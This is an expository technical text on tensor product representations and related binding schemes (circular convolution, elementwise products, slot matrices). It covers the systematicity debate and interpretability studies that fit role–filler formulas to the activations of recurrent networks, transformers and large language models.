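A filler can itself be a TPR. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, develops this for binary trees, in which every branching point has a left and a right child. If p and q encode the two children, the whole tree is

s = p ⊗ r₀ + q ⊗ r₁

where r₀ is the role vector for a left child and r₁ the one for a right child. For "cats chase dogs", let the left child be "cats" and the right child the phrase "chase dogs". The phrase is chase ⊗ r₀ + dogs ⊗ r₁, so the sentence is

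s = cats ⊗ r₀ + chase ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + dogs ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁

The role of "chase" is now r₀ ⊗ r₁, meaning "left child of the right child". With only two basic role vectors, we can build a role for every position in every tree.

This handles Fodor and Pylyshyn's example "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", which seemed to require roles such as "agent of loving Mary". Leaving out "and", we can make the first clause the left child and the second the right child. "Mary" then has the role r₁ ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₀ and "Sally" has r₁ ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁, so swapping them changes the encoding.

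The cost is in dimensions. Each step down the tree multiplies in another role vector, which needs at least two entries, so a symbol at depth k takes up d × 2ᵏ entries. Tables of different sizes can't be added together, so Smolensky gives each depth its own block of units. A network that can represent trees down to depth D needs

d(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴰ) = d(2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1)

dimensions. If d = 100, this gives:

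| Greatest depth | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 5 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 204,700 |
| 20 | 209,715,100 |

A separate register for every possible position would take as many dimensions, so the products save nothing here. Most of the dimensions are also reserved for positions that any given sentence leaves empty. A 20-word sentence whose tree branches only to the right has depth 19 and needs about 105 million dimensions, whereas a flat string with 20 positions needs 2,000. In his 1990 paper, Smolensky already acknowledged the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units, and later schemes compress the products to a fixed size.

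### Operations on whole structures

A network can rearrange a structure without first taking it apart. To swap the fillers of two roles, we multiply T by the matrix

M = u₁r₂ᵀ + u₂r₁ᵀ

The first term reads out role 1 and writes the result into role 2, and the second term does the reverse. In the example, M has rows (1, 1) and (0, −1). Multiplying the first arrangement by M gives the second arrangement, with rows (4, 1) and (1, 2). M does not depend on the fillers a and b, so this one linear map swaps the two children of any tree, even if they are entire subtrees.

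Smolensky shows that three operations on trees are linear: extracting either child, making a tree the left or right child of a new one, and replacing each symbol according to a fixed list. Combining these operations gives another linear map, so one matrix can replace a long symbolic procedure. His example turns the syntactic tree of "Few world leaders are admired by George Bush" into the logical form admire(George Bush, few world leaders). The network does this in one matrix multiplication, without first extracting the subject or the verb.

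These maps handle each filler–role pair separately, so they cannot perform operations that depend on what else the structure contains. *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars* (beim Graben and Gerth, 2018) encodes the trees of a formal theory of grammar as TPRs. One of the theory's basic operations joins two trees, and the result depends on whether the first is a single word or a larger tree. The paper proves that piecewise linear maps can carry out the theory's operations. Such a map is linear within each case, but choosing the case is nonlinear.

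Inference can require multiplying whole representations. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) encodes a fact such as "the apple is with John at time 2" as the tensor product of four vectors, one each for the relation, the apple, John and the time. If each vector has 100 entries, the product has 100 million. To infer that the apple is in the kitchen, the system has to combine this fact with "John is in the kitchen at time 2" and check that John is the same in both, using an operation that is bilinear in the two facts.

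### The dispute over constituents

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, deny that TPRs explain systematicity. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, they count one expression as a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does, as "Jack" does whenever someone writes "Jack loves Jill". The parts of a TPR fail this test. When the four units in the example hold 4, 3, 1 and −1, the pattern (1, 2) for a does not appear in them. (The pattern for b does appear, in the second column, but only because the second entry of r₁ happens to be zero.) Fodor and McLaughlin's main objection is that what does not occur cannot cause anything, so the network's processes cannot be sensitive to these constituents.

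In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini (1996) discusses two more of Fodor and McLaughlin's objections. One is that a vector has no unique decomposition. The table with rows (4, 3) and (1, −1) is equally the sum of (4, 1) in a role (1, 0) and (3, −1) in a role (0, 1). The other is that nothing about connectionism makes systematicity necessary. An engineer could just as well build a network that can represent "a loves b" only if it can represent some unrelated sentence. Fodor and McLaughlin maintain that systematicity is built into classical systems.

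Fodor and McLaughlin were answering papers from 1987 and 1988 in which Smolensky had replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His later work makes a similar argument. On his view, symbols accurately describe the function that a network computes, but the network operates only on activations, and no algorithm over symbols describes the steps from input to output. The constituents therefore don't have to be causes. The activations cause the output, and the symbolic description explains why the results are systematic.

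The unbinding formula makes the causal objection look weak. Multiplying T by u₁ returns the filler a regardless of b, and would return a different vector if role 1 had a different filler. The result therefore depends on the constituent, even though the constituent does not occur separately in T. A semi-local TPR does contain every filler as a separate pattern, and an invertible matrix converts it into a fully distributed TPR with the same information. This change of coordinates seems unlikely to remove the network's sensitivity to structure.

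On decomposition, Guarini replies that classical systems also need a convention, or they might split "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In a TPR network, the weights that perform the unbinding determine the decomposition. This is a good answer for a network that someone has designed, but in a trained network nobody knows the roles beforehand, so researchers have to propose role schemes and test them.

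Guarini also argues that TPRs do guarantee systematicity. Given vectors for Jack, Jill and loving, and for the roles of subject, verb and object, the same multiplications and additions that produce "Jack loves Jill" also produce "Jill loves Jack". Fodor and McLaughlin's counterexample concerns neural networks in general, not networks that use this scheme. Classical theories need a similar assumption, since one could write a grammar in which "Jack" may only be a subject. (If anything, TPRs are too permissive, because they can also put "loves" in the subject role.)

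According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print by 1994 that connectionists had a non-classical explanation of systematicity. Part of the disagreement is over what "classical" means. Aydede argues that a system has a language of thought if its representations have combinatorial structure and its processes are sensitive to that structure, whether or not the constituents occur separately. By this standard, a working TPR system would explain systematicity but would not be an alternative to the language of thought.

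Fodor and McLaughlin are still right that a neural network need not be systematic, for example if it encodes each pair atomically. TPRs can explain systematicity in a system that learns only if there is also a reason why it learns to use the same vector for each filler in every role.

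## Binding in a fixed number of dimensions

The outer product of two vectors with n entries each has n² entries, and nesting increases the size further, but a network layer has a fixed width. In the 1990s, several researchers therefore designed operations that bind two vectors into a third of the same length. These schemes are called vector symbolic architectures (VSAs). According to *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, they all descend from Smolensky's outer product and use some function to reduce its n² entries to n.

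### Circular convolution

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, binds a role r to a filler f by circular convolution:

(r ⊛ f)ⱼ = Σₖ rₖ fⱼ₋ₖ

Here j and k run from 0 to n − 1, and the subscripts wrap around, so f₋₁ is the last entry of f. For r = (2, 1, −1) and f = (1, 3, −2), the outer product is

| | f₀ = 1 | f₁ = 3 | f₂ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ = 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| r₁ = 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
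| r₂ = −1 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Convolution sums this table along its wrap-around diagonals. The first entry of the result is the sum of the products whose subscripts add to 0 or 3, which is 2 − 2 − 3 = −3. The other two entries are 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 and −4 + 3 − 1 = −2, so r ⊛ f = (−3, 9, −2).

To recover the filler, Plate convolves the result with r* = (r₀, r₂, r₁), which is r with the entries after the first in reverse order. In the example this gives (5, 19, −16). Dividing by 6, the squared length of r, gives (0.83, 3.17, −2.67), which is close to f but not equal to it, because r* ⊛ r is (6, −1, −1) and exact recovery would require (6, 0, 0). Plate draws the entries of his vectors at random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n. For large n, r* ⊛ r is then close to (1, 0, 0, …), and convolving any vector with (1, 0, 0, …) leaves it unchanged. An exact inverse usually exists too, but it tends to have a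 larger magnitude than r*, and it magnifies any noise in the stored vector.

This method relies on the vectors looking random, which is not guaranteed once a network adjusts them. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) adds a projection step to deal with the numerical problems of unbinding.

### How many pairs fit

A structure is again a sum over its pairs, r₁ ⊛ f₁ + … + rₖ ⊛ fₖ. Convolving the sum with r₁* gives a noisy copy of f₁, plus k − 1 terms that resemble random vectors. The system therefore needs a clean-up memory that stores every vector it might have to output. It picks the stored vector whose inner product with the noisy copy is largest.

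According to Plate's variance formulas, this inner product averages 1 for the right filler, with a variance of about (k + 5)/n, and 0 for a wrong filler, with a variance of at most about (k + 2)/n. The standard deviation therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. With 512 entries, it is about 0.10 for a wrong filler with 3 pairs, 0.17 with 12 and 0.31 with 48. With 48 pairs, the best of a thousand wrong candidates typically scores about 1, which is the right filler's average score.

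Plate also gives an approximate formula for the number of entries needed to identify all k pairs, with m candidate vectors and a probability q of making any error:

n ≈ 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

For 1,024 candidates and an error rate of one in a thousand, the vector needs about 520 entries to hold three pairs and another 140 for each further pair. With 50,000 candidates, each further pair still takes only about 158 entries. But the vector holds just enough information to recognise the fillers, not to reconstruct them. Picking out three pairs from 1,024 items takes at most 60 bits, which is very little for 512 numbers.

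Convolution is not obviously worthwhile for flat structures. A tensor product representation with three-entry role vectors stores three 512-entry fillers exactly, in 1,536 numbers. The advantage of convolution is in nesting, because an encoded clause has the same length as an encoded word and can fill a role in a larger sentence. Plate simulated this with 512-entry vectors, using similar vectors for all the people. For "Mark ate the fish", unbinding the agent gave an inner product of 0.62 with Mark and 0.47 with the runner-up, John. For "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", unbinding the agent of the inner clause in one step gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul. Cleaning up the inner clause first avoids the extra noise, but this works only if the clean-up memory already contains that clause.

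Convolution also gives the same result in either order, so if every verb uses the same role vectors, the agent of an object clause has the same role as the object of an agent clause. Plate suggests using separate role vectors for each verb, or shuffling the entries of one vector before convolving. Other schemes bind by matrix multiplication, which depends on order. One such scheme in *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) rearranges the second vector into a matrix and multiplies the first vector by it.

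### Elementwise products and binary codes

The Fourier transform, a fixed linear change of coordinates, turns circular convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication. Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme skips the transform and multiplies random vectors entry by entry, where each entry is 1 or −1. Each entry squares to 1, so multiplying by the role a second time undoes the binding exactly. For example, the role (1, −1, −1, 1) and the filler (1, 1, −1, −1) give (1, −1, 1, −1), and multiplying this by the role restores the filler. When several bound pairs are summed, the other pairs still add noise to the recovered filler.

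Kanerva's binary spatter codes use vectors of zeros and ones and bind them with exclusive or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. This is equivalent to binding by multiplication if we write the bit 0 as 1 and the bit 1 as −1.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, discuss Kanerva's example of answering the question "What's the dollar of Mexico?" The vector for the United States is the sum of name × USA, capital × Washington and currency × dollar, and the vector for Mexico has the same form. Multiplying the two vectors gives nine terms. In three of them the roles match and cancel, which leaves USA × Mexico, Washington × Mexico City and dollar × peso. Multiplying everything by "dollar" turns dollar × peso into the vector for "peso", while the other eight terms act as noise, so the system doesn't need to look up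 that the dollar is a currency.

### Compressed tensor products

In all these schemes, each entry of the bound vector is a fixed weighted sum of entries of the outer product. Convolution adds up the diagonals, while entry-by-entry multiplication keeps the main diagonal and discards the rest. We can therefore write the binding as P vec(f ⊗ r), where vec lists the entries of a table in a single column and P is a fixed matrix with n rows and n² columns. Because P is linear, it makes no difference whether we compress each pair or the whole sum:

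Σ P vec(fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) = P vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

The right-hand side is a tensor product representation multiplied by a matrix. McCoy and colleagues state that all the major VSAs can be written this way, citing Smolensky and Tesar (2006) among others. So when a tensor product representation with a suitable matrix fits a network's activations well, the network may be using any member of the family.

P reduces n² numbers to n, so many different tables end up as the same vector. Entry-by-entry multiplication cannot bind (1, 0) to (0, 1), because their product is zero. Frady and colleagues used several operations to bind and then unbind vectors, and checked how well the result matched the original. Entry-by-entry multiplication did best when most entries were nonzero and very poorly when few were.

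We can sometimes still reverse the compression if we know enough about the input vectors. Frady and colleagues consider two vectors, each a weighted sum of a few vectors from a known dictionary, and prove that their entry-by-entry product is a compressed form of the outer product of the two lists of weights. Since most of the weights are zero, compressed sensing, which recovers long vectors that are mostly zeros from a smaller number of measurements, can sometimes recover the outer product. In one simulation, 40 dimensions were enough to recover the weights of a single vector, but recovering the outer product took more than 140. With too few dimensions, this kind of recovery fails abruptly, whereas the usual readout by inner products gets worse gradually.

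McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, compared the binding operations on a trained network that encoded up to six digits in a 60-entry vector and then produced them in reverse order. They used each operation, followed by a learned matrix, to fit an approximation to this vector, and counted how often the network still gave the right answer when they replaced the vector with the approximation. The roles counted positions either from the right or from both ends.

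| Binding operation | Entries per filler or role | From the right | From both ends | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product | 20 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 24,000 |
| Circular convolution | 20 | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1,500 |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 96.4% | 6.6% | 4,600 |
| Entry-by-entry product | 20 | 61.7% | 38.6% | 1,500 |
| Entry-by-entry product | 60 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 4,600 |

With enough entries, the entry-by-entry product did as well as the outer product with a fifth of the parameters. The 6.6% for convolution probably reflects a training failure, because a model with roles that count from both ends can always leave the count from the left unused, so a solution at least as good as the 96.4% one must exist.

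### Matrix slots

Convolution with a fixed role is multiplication by a matrix. For r = (2, 1, −1), the matrix has rows (2, −1, 1), (1, 2, −1) and (−1, 1, 2), and multiplying it by f = (1, 3, −2) gives (−3, 9, −2), as before. Entry-by-entry multiplication by a fixed role is also multiplication by a matrix, with the role's entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The Ax + By scheme for ordered pairs drops the role vectors and allows any matrix for each position. Wattenberg and Viégas describe each matrix as a slot into which a network can write data. For longer lists,

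h = A₁f₁ + A₂f₂ + … + Aₖfₖ

To check whether slot j contains a concept with vector v, we take the inner product of h with Aⱼv. The slots need not occupy separate parts of the layer. If the matrices are random and orthogonal, each additional filled slot adds about 1/n to the variance of this inner product, the same as each additional pair does with convolution. Slots can also encode trees in a fixed width by representing a parent with children c₁ and c₂ as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂. A grandchild's vector is then multiplied by a product such as M₁M₂, which has the same dimensions as M₁ and generally differs from M₂M₁.

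Wattenberg and Viégas note that slots resemble the output of an attention layer, which adds transformed vectors from other tokens, while tensor-based schemes have no obvious counterpart in modern networks. For fixed roles, however, slots and tensor products are the same encoding.

### Why slots and tensor products coincide for fixed roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximate a network's activations by

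h = W vec(Σ fⱼrⱼᵀ) + b

This is a linearly transformed TPR, a tensor product representation that has been flattened into a vector and passed through a matrix W and a constant offset b. Let vec stack the columns of the table on top of one another. The k-th column of f rⱼᵀ is f times rⱼₖ, the k-th entry of rⱼ. If we cut W into blocks W₁, W₂, …, one for each column, we get

W vec(f rⱼᵀ) = rⱼ₁W₁f + rⱼ₂W₂f + … = Aⱼf, where Aⱼ = Σₖ rⱼₖWₖ

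So every linearly transformed TPR is a sum of slots, plus b. Each role's slot matrix is a weighted sum of the blocks of W, with the entries of the role vector as the weights. For the roles (1, 0) and (1, 1), the slot matrices are W₁ and W₁ + W₂.

Conversely, given any slot matrices A₁, …, Aₖ, we can assign each position a one-hot role vector and form W by placing the slot matrices side by side. The TPR is then semi-local, with one filler per column, so W multiplies each filler by its own matrix and adds the results to give A₁f₁ + … + Aₖfₖ.

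For fixed roles, "additive with position-specific matrices" and "multiplicative" describe the same code. The interaction term of a slot code is (Aⱼ − Ā)(f − f̄), where Aⱼ is the matrix for slot j, Ā is the average slot matrix, f is the filler vector, and f̄ is the average filler vector. This term is a product of one part that depends on the role and another that depends on the filler. A network can produce such a code by applying a different matrix at each position, without computing an outer product.

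If the fillers are one-hot, like the roles, each pair's vector is a column of a slot matrix and can take any value, so an atomic pair encoding is also a linearly transformed TPR. The claim that a network uses slots or tensor products is therefore informative only if the filler vectors have fewer dimensions than there are fillers, or if something else forces the pairs to share structure.

### Where they part

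Tensor products differ from slots when roles share dimensions. Ten unrestricted slots need ten separate matrices, each with 409,600 entries if the fillers have 100 entries and the layer has 4,096 units. If the role vectors have five entries, all ten slot matrices are weighted sums of the same five matrices, with each role vector's entries as the weights. Similar roles then have similar matrices, and adding a role requires only five new numbers.

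The digit-reversing network shows little sign of such sharing. McCoy and colleagues varied the sizes of the filler and role vectors while keeping their product at 60. Accuracy was 99% with six-entry role vectors, but fell to 67%, 37% and 14% with five, four and three entries. Since the sequences had up to six positions, the network seems to have six slots, none of which is a mixture of the others. The fillers were easier to compress. Three-entry vectors for the ten digits still gave 82% accuracy, which suggests that the digit vectors in different slots are related.

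Roles can also vary continuously. The formula for Aⱼ gives a matrix for any role vector, so it can represent a position halfway between the second and the third, which a list of slots cannot. Plate points out that a vector can be convolved with itself a fractional number of times, and that these fractional powers can represent paths through continuous space.

Finally, a network may compute its roles from the input. In the contextual schemes of Smolensky and colleagues, the role "preceded by x and followed by y" is an outer product that contains the vector for x. With 50,000 words there are 2.5 billion such roles, far too many for separate matrices, but the network can build each one from word vectors it already has. *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (2019) describes a network that computes a role vector and a filler vector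 for every word and takes their outer product. The role vector is a weighted average of learned role vectors. The matrix that multiplies the filler therefore changes from one input to the next, so the network has to multiply two of its own activations, which no fixed set of matrices can do.

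## Recurrent networks: fitting role–filler structure to learned encodings

Researchers designed the binding schemes described so far, but a network that learns from examples may encode structure differently. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues introduced a method for testing whether a trained network's activations have the form of a tensor product representation. They applied it to recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size vector, the hidden state, after reading each element.

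### The fitting method

The networks have two parts. An encoder reads the input, and its final hidden state is a single vector E. A decoder then has to produce the whole output from E. The method has four steps:

1. Train the encoder and decoder on some task, then freeze their weights.
2. Choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to every element of every input.
3. Learn a vector for each filler, a vector for each role and a matrix W, so that W vec(Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ) comes as close as possible to E on the training inputs.
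4. For new inputs, compute this approximation and give it to the original decoder in place of E, with no further training.

Substitution accuracy is the share of new inputs for which the decoder still produces the entire output correctly. It is easier to interpret than the distance between E and the approximation, because a small error can destroy information that the decoder needs, and a large one can be harmless.

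The matrix W is essential. For one network, the method reached 99% accuracy with W and 0.02% without it. Without W, each unit of the network would have to match a single entry of the filler–role table.

### Digit sequences

The first networks copied sequences of one to six digits. McCoy and colleagues generated 50,000 sequences, set aside 5,000 for the final test, and compared three architectures. Unidirectional networks read from left to right. Bidirectional networks have one half that reads from left to right and another that reads from right to left. Tree-based networks merge neighbouring digits step by step, following a tree that a fixed rule builds from the digits. E had 60 entries, and the filler and role vectors had 20 each.

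The six role schemes assign roles to digits differently. In the sequence 3116, the role of the digit 6 is "fourth from the left" in the first scheme, "first from the right" in the second, and a combination of both in the third. Its role is "after 1, at the end" in the neighbour scheme and "right child of the right child" in the tree scheme. The last scheme gives every digit the same role, so the encoding is a bag of words, which records only which elements occur and how often.

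McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to reverse the digits, to sort them, and to interleave them by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. These are the substitution accuracies, averaged over five training runs:

| Network and task | From left | From right | Both ends | Neighbours | Tree | Same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidirectional, copying | 87.1% | 11.2% | 99.2% | 27.9% | 24.6% | 0.1% |
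| Bidirectional, copying | 9.7% | 12.4% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 12.8% | 0.6% |
| Tree-based, copying | 4.1% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 95.8% | 0.9% |
| Unidirectional, reversing | 6.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 17.7% | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| Unidirectional, interleaving | 26.9% | 18.1% | 99.2% | 62.8% | 35.7% | 0.3% |
| Unidirectional, sorting | 89.5% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 89.0% | 89.2% |

The roles depend on the task. The copying network mostly uses positions numbered from the left and the reversing network positions numbered from the right, while interleaving requires both. For sorting, the output depends only on which digits occur, and a bag of words fits about as well as any other scheme. The number of role vectors doesn't explain the differences, since the neighbour scheme has 121 possible roles and the scheme that combines both positions has only 21.

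The roles also depend on the architecture, more on the decoder than the encoder. For a unidirectional encoder trained with a tree-based decoder to copy digits, tree roles gave 88% and counting from both ends gave 9%. With a tree-based encoder and a unidirectional decoder, tree roles gave 53% and counting from both ends gave 87%.

No role scheme fitted the bidirectional networks. They copied only 83% of sequences correctly, so they may not have learned a reliable encoding. However, networks with a unidirectional encoder and a bidirectional decoder copied 95% correctly, but the best schemes still reached only 40%. These networks may use roles that nobody tested, or an encoding that is not a tensor product representation.

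High substitution accuracy is good evidence that E is a sum over filler–role pairs. This is a notable finding, because a recurrent network applies nonlinear functions at every step and need not combine the contributions of different digits by addition. High accuracy is much weaker evidence that each pair's vector is a product, because with 20-entry vectors for only ten digits and six positions, the method would fit an atomic pair encoding equally well. The evidence for products comes from the reversing network, where three-entry digit vectors still gave a fairly good fit.

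Later fits to recurrent networks were even closer. Zhang and McCoy report an average substitution accuracy of 99.97% for three types of recurrent network that copied or reversed six-token sequences. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the method to transformers, including large language models.

### Sentence encoders

In the 2018 paper, McCoy and colleagues also examined four published networks that turn an English sentence into a vector. InferSent and SPINN had learned to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, Skip-thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model to rate film reviews. Because these networks have no decoder that repeats the sentence, the researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors and counted how often a classifier gave the same answer for the approximation as for the original.

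For sentiment, paraphrase and similarity classifiers, a bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. For entailment, roles helped some encoders. Tree roles raised the agreement from 58% to 76% for SPINN and from 49% to 67% for the sentiment model. InferSent improved only from 71% to 77%, and Skip-thought stayed at about 37% with every scheme, close to chance for three possible answers.

Analogies between sentences also revealed some structure. If roles are numbered from the left, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both differences leave only "now" in third position. The equation fails if roles are numbered from the right. In all four encoders, the analogies implied by a bag of words held less well than those implied by any other scheme. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders combine a bag of words with incomplete information about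 structure. They attribute this to the training tasks, which, like sorting, gave the networks little reason to track word order.

### Learning the roles

The method can fail just because the researcher did not think of the right roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) therefore used a second recurrent network to assign roles. For each word, this network computes a weighted average of 50 learned role vectors, and a penalty during training pushes the weights towards a single role.

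They tested this on SCAN, an artificial task in which a network translates commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. A recurrent network with 100 units translated 98.5% of new commands correctly. Among the hand-made role schemes, the neighbour scheme reached a substitution accuracy of 44%, and none of the others exceeded 11%. The learned roles reached 94%. Keeping only the highest-weighted role for each word reduced this to 87%, but refitting the vectors with those roles fixed raised it to 93%.

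The second network used only 16 of the 50 roles, and some of them are easy to interpret. One occurs only with the word "and". Another occurs only in commands that contain "after", which reverses the order of the two actions it joins. In those commands, the last word before "after" and the last word of the whole command each have a characteristic role. "Twice" or "thrice" would appear in these positions, so the decoder could use the words there to determine how many times to repeat an action.

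Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that reproduce the role assignments exactly for 98.7% of the 20,910 possible commands. The rules are complicated. For example, before "and", the role of "opposite" depends on whether its part of the command ends in "thrice". The encoding is therefore a sum over filler–role pairs only if a word's role can depend on other words, which is a weaker claim than the one for the digit networks. Almost any encoding would fit with enough freedom in assigning roles, but 47 rules for about 150,000 words leave little room for memorising individual cases.

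To test whether individual words have the right effect, Soulos and colleagues edited the fitted vectors. They subtracted the product for "opposite" and its role from the vector for "jump opposite left", then added the product for "around" and the same role. The decoder should then produce the actions for "jump around left". This test is stricter than substitution when, as here, the rules give "opposite" and "around" different roles, because the edit creates a word–role pair that does not normally occur. The outputs were correct about 90% of the time after one edit and about 60% after eight successive edits.

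For the four sentence encoders, learned roles generally fitted only somewhat better than the hand-made schemes, and for Skip-thought a bag of words had a slightly smaller error than learned roles did.

### Positions stored as magnitudes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) reported an apparent counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks of different sizes to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. Unlike McCoy and colleagues' decoders, these networks received each token they produced as their next input.

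Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate subspace for each position. They applied activation patching to the part of the hidden state that was supposed to hold a position. The output changed as expected in 91% of cases with 512 units and in 100% with 1,024, but never with 48 or 64. At 256 units, it changed as expected in 97% of cases when they used subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, compared with 18% for single tokens.

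The smallest networks used neither. These networks have gates, which control how much of each unit's value a new token overwrites. As the sequence went on, all the gates gradually closed, so each token left a fainter trace than the one before. Csordás and colleagues concluded that a token's direction encodes its identity and its magnitude encodes its position. They call this an onion representation, and illustrate it with a toy model:

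h = f₀ + 0.4 f₁ + 0.16 f₂ + … = Σ γʲfⱼ, with γ = 0.4

Here fⱼ is the vector for the token in position j, counting from 0. Because γ is less than ½, the first token outweighs all the later ones combined, so the network can identify it. The network outputs this token, receives it as its next input and subtracts its vector from h. The second token now has the largest weight, and the network repeats these steps for each remaining token.

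The toy model is exactly a tensor product representation with one-entry role vectors rⱼ = γʲ. It binds tokens to positions, since swapping a and b in the first two positions changes h by 0.6(a − b). But its roles are single numbers, and any two numbers are linearly dependent, so exact linear unbinding is impossible. As with the earlier one-entry roles 1 and 2, the encodings of bb, ba, ab and aa lie in that order along a line, so a linear probe can identify the first token but not the second.

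Trained networks are less tidy. To replace a token x in position j with x̂, Csordás and colleagues add sⱼ ⊙ (x̂ − x) to the hidden state, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and

sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

All the letters except j now stand for learned vectors with one entry per unit, so each unit can have its own rate of decay. The role vectors sⱼ also have one entry per unit, and those for different positions can be linearly independent. Entry-by-entry multiplication is a compressed form of the outer product, so the code still belongs to the tensor product family, but the argument that linear readout must fail no longer applies because it assumed one-entry roles.

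In practice, with 64 units, the edits produced the intended sequence 87% of the time, but a linear probe recovered only 1% of the sequences, and a small nonlinear network reading all positions at once recovered 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without feeding their outputs back, the linear probe recovered 89%. So 64 units are enough for a mostly linearly readable encoding, and the small networks learned the onion encoding only when feedback let the decoder remove tokens one at a time. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that the decoder largely determines the roles. Their reversing network, which had no such feedback, shows no sign of an onion encoding, since substitution accuracy with one-entry role vectors was 0.14%.

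The edits alone could not have shown that a network uses the onion code, because they also succeeded 94% of the time in networks with 1,024 units, which do have separate subspaces. The formula can approximate both kinds of code because it has a different decay rate for each unit.

Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong claim that networks encode all concepts as directions, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as one. The small networks have no separate direction for "a in second position". They still build the hidden state approximately as a sum of products, but they read it nonlinearly. An onion is also a limited memory, because the network can retrieve the tokens only in a fixed order.

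In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found a modified version of this scheme in a recurrent network trained to repeat real English words sound by sound. Later sounds again had smaller magnitudes, but the direction for a given sound also turned from position to position, until the directions for distant positions were nearly orthogonal. The researchers edited single sounds to turn real words into invented ones. These edits succeeded 63% of the time with the onion formula and 72% of the time with a formula whose scale factors oscillate as they shrink. Edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position never worked. Momeni and colleagues interpret both formulas as compressed tensor product representations that differ only in their role vectors.

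## Transformers and large language models: replacing activations with a role–filler formula

A recurrent network has to fit a whole sequence into one vector, so it must combine the elements. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, and might leave each word in its own vector. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues tested whether transformers and other networks nevertheless build encodings of the form W vec(Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ) + b. As in 2018, they fit the formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and counted how often the network still gave the right answer.

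### Letter lists in four architectures

The first networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. They had four architectures: a multilayer perceptron, which takes in the whole list at once; a recurrent network; a standard transformer; and a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can see only the vector at the first letter, so the encoder has to pack the entire list into that vector. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of each architecture on each task, and all of them learned it almost perfectly. They then fitted five role schemes to every network, for a total of 600 fits.

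With roles that count from both ends, average substitution accuracy was 97.3% for the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists and above 99% for the other eleven combinations of architecture and task. Counting from the left generally worked better for copying and counting from the right for reversing, while most of the interleaving networks required both. A bag of words failed on all three tasks.

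The neighbour scheme, in which a letter's role is the pair of letters around it, did worse in every case than counting from both ends, although it has 729 roles and counting from both ends has 21. A scheme therefore does not succeed just because it has more parameters. Once the roles are fixed, the formula is also quite restrictive. It implies exact analogies between lists, like those between sentences in the 2018 tests, and a nonlinear network need not satisfy them.

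The fit was looser for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the best of six schemes reached 87% for the standard transformer and 94% for the recurrent network. These networks may use untested roles, or their encodings may match the formula only roughly.

### The vector at the full stop

In a language model, the vector at each token can reflect only that token and earlier ones, so the vector at the full stop is the first that can carry information about the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues examined this vector at five layers in each of seven open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. The inputs were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex ones such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer".

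These models have no part that turns the full stop's vector back into a sentence, so the researchers trained a separate six-layer transformer to do it. They counted an answer as correct only if every word was right. This decoder recovered all the simple sentences, typically more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences. They then gave the same decoder the formula's output, without having trained it on any such output.

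For simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy. For lists, a scheme with only 12 roles, which counts from both ends, did about as well as the real vectors. A scheme with 301 roles, in which a word's role is the word before it, did much worse.

For complex sentences, McCoy and colleagues compared roles based on counting from both ends of the sentence with syntactic roles such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". Counting fitted much better, which surprised them because earlier work had found plenty of syntactic information in language models. Perhaps the decoder favoured word order because its task was to write the words out in order. To check, they trained new decoders to produce the sentence's syntactic tree instead, and counting still fitted better. The vector at the full stop thus seems to store mainly the order of the words, from which a decoder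 can work out the syntax, though vectors at other tokens may be different.

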